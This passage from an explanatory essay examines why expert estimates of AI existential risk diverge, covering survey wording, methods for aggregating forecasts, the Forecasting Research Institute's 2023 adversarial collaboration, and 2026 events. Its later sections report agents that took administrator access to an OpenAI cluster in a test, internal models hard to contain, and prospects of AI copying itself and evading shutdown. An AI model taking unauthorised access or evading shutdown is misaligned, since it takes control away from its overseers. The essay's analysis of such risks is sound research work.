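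In an earlier wave, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. This is a forecast of how the panel would answer, but it is easy to mistake for a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% would choose the rapid scenario would see no chance of most panelists choosing it. The organisers changed their wording in late 2025 after readers pointed out the problem.

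Short-range forecasts can be checked against results. In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts predicted the longest task that any AI model would complete with 80% reliability on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. One question proves little, but if the experts generally underestimate the pace of progress, their higher estimates of the risk are the relevant ones.

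### Numbers from well-known people

Public statements by individuals attract more attention than group medians do. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio estimated a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The paper also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as predicting a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

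Several more estimates appeared in September 2026. Veiga reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed with Coxon's concern and put the chance above 10%. It also mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A year earlier, Nate Soares had told The Times that the probability was "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025).

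These statements show that some people close to the technology are seriously worried, but not how many, because the speakers aren't a random sample. A researcher who resigns over a 10% risk of extinction makes the news, while one who thinks the risk is 0.01% and stays at work does not. Executives may also have commercial or political reasons for sounding alarmed or reassuring.

The estimates also differ in the periods, conditions and outcomes they cover. At a constant rate, a 10% chance within a decade is about 1% a year, while a 70% chance within three years is about 33% a year. Williams's figure applies only if governments and companies do nothing to slow development, and Bengio's covers catastrophes in general.

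### Combining the answers

Combining a group's forecasts into a single number requires choosing a method, and that choice can matter as much as the forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of losing control at 0.1% and another at 25%. (In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, sceptical and concerned groups gave 0.12% and 20% for an existential catastrophe.) The ordinary average is about 12.6%.

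The main alternative is to average the odds geometrically. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so the two forecasters' odds are 0.001/0.999 and 0.25/0.75. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives

√(0.001001 × 0.3333) ≈ 0.0183

which corresponds to a probability of 0.0183/1.0183, or about 1.8%. The same two opinions have produced results that differ by a factor of seven.

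The ordinary average makes sense if one of the two forecasters is right and each is equally likely to be that one. It stays high as long as one of them is worried. The advantage of the geometric average is that combining the opinions before or after new information gives the same result. If a new incident doubles both forecasters' odds, for example, it also doubles the combined odds.

But the geometric average is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the sceptic changed 0.1% to 0.0001%, the ordinary average would barely move, while the geometric one would fall from 1.8% to about 0.06%. A single answer of zero would make it zero, whatever the other answers were. Seven forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a zero chance of AI causing extinction by 2100.

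Most of the surveys report medians, which a few extreme answers can't distort but which also ignore how worried the most worried people are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that the median answer to the first AI Impacts question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. A safeguard that is worthwhile only when the risk is above 10% would be justified using the mean but not the median. None of these methods shows how much evidence lies behind each answer, which Belief and Plausibility are meant to record.

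## Why the estimates diverge

People sometimes disagree about the risk from AI only because they answered different questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute gave two groups the same precisely defined question and had them argue about it for eight weeks, their median answers still differed by a factor of about 170.

### Eight weeks of argument

The project ran in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers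 expected them to put the chance above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The catastrophe could be either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

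The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on the danger. The two groups then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view and look for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

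| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered theirs, and another corrected a typing error. Three of the six concerned participants said they lowered their estimates because of how governments and the public had responded to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and they would have seen that response without joining the project. The arguments therefore changed people's estimates even less than the table suggests.

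Other adversarial collaborations have also had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in such a collaboration reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

Misunderstanding explains little of the gap. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out one notable omission. The sceptics left out a claim from the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. Lifland's criticism of Carlsmith's chain of premises also concerned whether to ask what must go wrong or what must go right.

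### The same people, different questions

The organisers also asked both groups about other outcomes.

| Event | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| AI does at least one of several kinds of severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

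The severe harms in the last row are extinction, a halving of the population because of misalignment, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' answers differ by a factor of 250 between the first row and the last. Changing the question therefore changed their answers by as much as the two groups originally differed.

The last row changes both the outcome and the period, so it can't show which matters more. The middle row suggests that a less extreme outcome closes only part of the gap. The longer period probably explains most of the remainder, though the table has no figure for low well-being by 2100. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. If a 30% chance over 1,000 years were spread perfectly evenly, the chance by 2100 would be about 2.7%.

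The two groups differed similarly on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This question is the closest in the project to loss of control. But one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether displacement would include people deferring to AI advisers that really did represent their interests, which many would not call a loss.

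The main question excludes a loss of control that people survive. If AI systems permanently ruled eight billion healthy people, that would not count as an existential catastrophe under the project's definition. The same commenter thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Someone who agreed and gave such outcomes a 20% chance would answer 4% if asked about extinction.

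Small changes in wording affect specialists' estimates less. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer to the question about inability to control AI was twice that for the general question, but the means were closer, at 19.4% and 16.2%. For another question, researchers divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, an average of only 9%, even though they were assuming that machines would come to outperform people at every task. Having to leave room for good outcomes probably lowered the figure. These differences all amount to a factor of about two.

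The public is far more sensitive to wording. In research for the 2022 tournament, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. Someone who only means "very unlikely" may write 1% in one format and one in a million in another.

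People also sometimes misstate the time period an estimate covers when they repeat it. In September 2026 Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% "within the next decade". A sceptical reply, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), restated this as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

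Differences in definition and time period can explain why two published estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, but not why the sceptics said 0.12% and the concerned participants said 20%, because both groups were answering the same question.

### Who gets asked

Recruitment explains some of that gap. The organisers filled one group with people who had answered below 1% and the other with people who seemed likely to answer above 10%. In the 2022 tournament, the median extinction forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of only eight. Picking committed representatives of each side, and asking them a slightly different question, raised the factor to 250 at the start of the project. The larger factor measures the distance between two camps and is a poor guide to how far apart two typical experts are.

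Estimates also depend on who chooses to take part. The audience at the Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5%, while AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2% on nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. But the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced for two years since the researchers' survey.

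Career choice has a similar effect, because someone who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 has little reason to spend a working life on it. The concerned participants in the 2023 project came partly from the effective altruism movement, which, Scientific American reports, has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat on a par with nuclear weapons. The job may also influence the belief, since working among people who share a view probably strengthens it.

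One possible explanation is that safety specialists know things that other AI researchers don't. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people, mostly academic machine learning researchers. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

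The table gives average agreement with four of Field's statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
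| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three professions nearly agree about whether an advanced AI would try to preserve itself, but they disagree much more about whether people could stop it. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

Many respondents did not know the field's basic terms. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, though much of Carlsmith's argument depends on it. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

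The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in that belief. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who worry about the risks read more about them. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part.

Field included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. None had a clear effect on respondents' views. A five-minute reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 project read and argued for a median of 80 hours, and their median estimate moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity may explain why a busy engineer dismisses the risk, but it explains almost none of the gap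 between the project's two groups.

### Starting assumptions and the burden of proof

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Such different starting points can keep people in disagreement indefinitely, even if they interpret every new event the same way. A sceptic would need nearly eight pieces of evidence, each strong enough to double the odds of catastrophe, to move from 0.12% to 20%. The same evidence would move the concerned participants from 20% to about 98%.

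Differences in forecasters' starting points could explain the whole gap between their estimates. Nobody has measured how much of the gap they actually explain, because each estimate combines a forecaster's starting point with everything that person has learned since.

Concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future. Commenters on the summary argued about who should bear the burden of proof. One suggested that the groups favour different kinds of argument because of the positions they hold. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a sceptic can point to the record, while anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain why it will happen.

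Another commenter accepted this but did not consider it an excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. In this commenter's view, if such an argument fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record, that strongly suggests it is flawed. The commenter added that people in AI safety have a personal stake, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2% or 3%.

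This is a fair challenge to the concerned group, though it assumes that people with a good record on short-range political questions are also good judges of a long argument about AI. Here, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, who bears the burden of proof doesn't determine how likely the danger is.

Trust may matter more than any argument. The organisers looked for near-term events that would change people's minds, and the most informative one for each group was its own peers changing their minds.

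### What would change people's minds

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The organisers then prepared four for participants to work on for about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

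Each cell in the table gives the concerned group's median first and the sceptics' second. The last column gives the expected value of learning the answer as a percentage of the expected value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
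| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 2.04% / 0% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that some technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 0% / 0.45% |
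| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 0% / 0% |

The first question was one of the best for bringing the sides together. The pair of opponents that Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical gave estimates 22.7 percentage points apart. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow this gap to about 21.5 points on average, a reduction of 5.35%. They estimated that any one near-term crux could explain roughly 5–10% of the gap.

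These shares are small partly because a forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who now says 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever say 1%. No question about 2030 could therefore look very informative to them in advance, although the events might still surprise them. The organisers also asked about each event separately, so they don't know how forecasters would react if several happened together.

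#### After powerful AI arrives

The two groups hardly disagreed about whether very capable AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe implies a chance of about 0.13% once the AI exists, and the concerned group's implies about 23%. Nearly all of the gap between their estimates therefore comes from what they expect to happen after such AI is built.

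Rosenberg and colleagues identify four disagreements about that period: how soon AI will be far beyond people at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society will respond to the danger. If the sceptics' figure were lower by a factor of 3.6 on each of the four, the differences would multiply to the entire gap, so no single disagreement has to be extreme. But the organisers did not measure the four separately, so nobody can say which contributes most.

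The concerned participants expected more government action than the sceptics did. They gave an 80% chance that the US would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, compared with the sceptics' 10%, but neither group thought such a rule would change its estimate. The sceptics' confidence must therefore come from something other than near-term regulation. Some explained that they expected testing and imperfect safeguards to be good enough. Others expected more time because they thought dangerous systems were further off.

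Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known version of this outlook. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because companies, workers and laws had to adapt first. They argue that a capable system does not automatically gain power, because it would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and businesses have their own reasons to avoid systems they can't control. They expect people to stay in charge through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted permissions.

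People who accept this account see each warning as a reason to fix problems. The concerned participants were less confident in such fixes, because they expected competition to push AI companies into taking risks and thought alignment might be too hard to solve in time.

### Forecasters' records

One way to choose between the camps would be to trust whichever has predicted AI progress better so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders said would take six months usually took six to 18 months.

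The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

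Forecasts have been more accurate in other cases. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for a test of AI research skills and fairly close on two other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This underestimate is worrying because an agent would need such skills to get out of a sandbox.

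These results are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates. Errors in the dates could also affect the risk estimates, because the sceptics place so much of their probability after 2100. If that probability is spread evenly over 1,000 years, the chance of harm before 2100 is 2.7%. If the harms arrived five times as fast, it would be about 13%.

But people who forecast AI capabilities well do not necessarily forecast catastrophe well. Both groups in the 2023 project expected powerful AI by 2100, so being right about that would not distinguish them. The sceptics gave a 20% probability that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave 10%. Neither group thought the answer would change its estimate of the risk by much.

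A catastrophe also depends on what companies, voters and governments do, and forecasters have been worse at predicting that. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions from 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves, followed by agents. He also expected a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs, which did not happen. *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others, is roughly on track technically but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026. Forecasters can predict benchmark scores by extending a trend line, but Nardo points out that they have no such line for how the public will react to a warning.

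AI systems may eventually help with the forecasting itself. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best of them now match or beat top human forecasters on standard questions. It is still unknown how much this skill declines on unusual questions. Among these, Alexander singles out conditional forecasts, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. The 2023 project relied on such forecasts to search for cruxes.

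### Whether the events of 2026 narrowed the gap

Many people close to the technology became more worried in 2026. In September Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The concerned group's most informative near-term crux would be reassuring only if three of five named researchers halved their estimates by 2030. Christiano and Nate Soares, whose estimate is at least 95%, are two of the five, and they show no sign of doing so.

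On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix the problem, and others want training to stop. The report gives no probabilities, and people who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. Even so, staff at these companies can now base their estimates on models that outside forecasters have never seen, a source of disagreement that mattered less in 2023.

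*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This shows wide concern, but the researchers' estimates may still differ, because people can want the same policy at very different probabilities. One of the 2023 sceptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying.

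Others interpreted the same events as confirming what they already thought. Shendruk argued that Hubinger's figure has no data behind it and distracts from what is really going on. Tucker and colleagues saw corporate negligence in the July incident. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay also offers a way to understand that incident without alarm, because the monitors OpenAI has since installed might have caught the agents before the breach. The incident fits their account less well in that they expect systems to earn trust in small matters before they can do great harm, whereas these agents did their damage in a test, before anyone had trusted them with real work.

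The 2023 forecasts suggest how far such an event should move each side. One question asked whether, by 2030, a developer would try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million because it had shown power-seeking behaviour. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model whose agents had taken administrator access to one of the company's clusters. Judges might disagree about whether that was power-seeking. If it was, the participants' answers imply that the concerned median should rise to 30% and the sceptics' to 0.2%. The gap between them would then have grown from about 20 percentage points to about 30, while the ratio would have fallen only from 167 to 150.

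Nobody has published new estimates from the same 22 people, so there is no direct measurement of whether the gap has changed. The event most likely to narrow it is the first in the table of cruxes, a finding by METR or a similar group that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance by the end of 2030. That already looks too low, since METR judged that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, though not keep one going against a determined company. Much depends on what counts as evading shutdown. One commenter asked whether an agent would only need to keep spare copies on rented servers, or would have to break into secure computing centres, which is far harder. If evaluators reach that finding, the sceptics' answers imply that their estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, while the concerned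 group's would be 25%.
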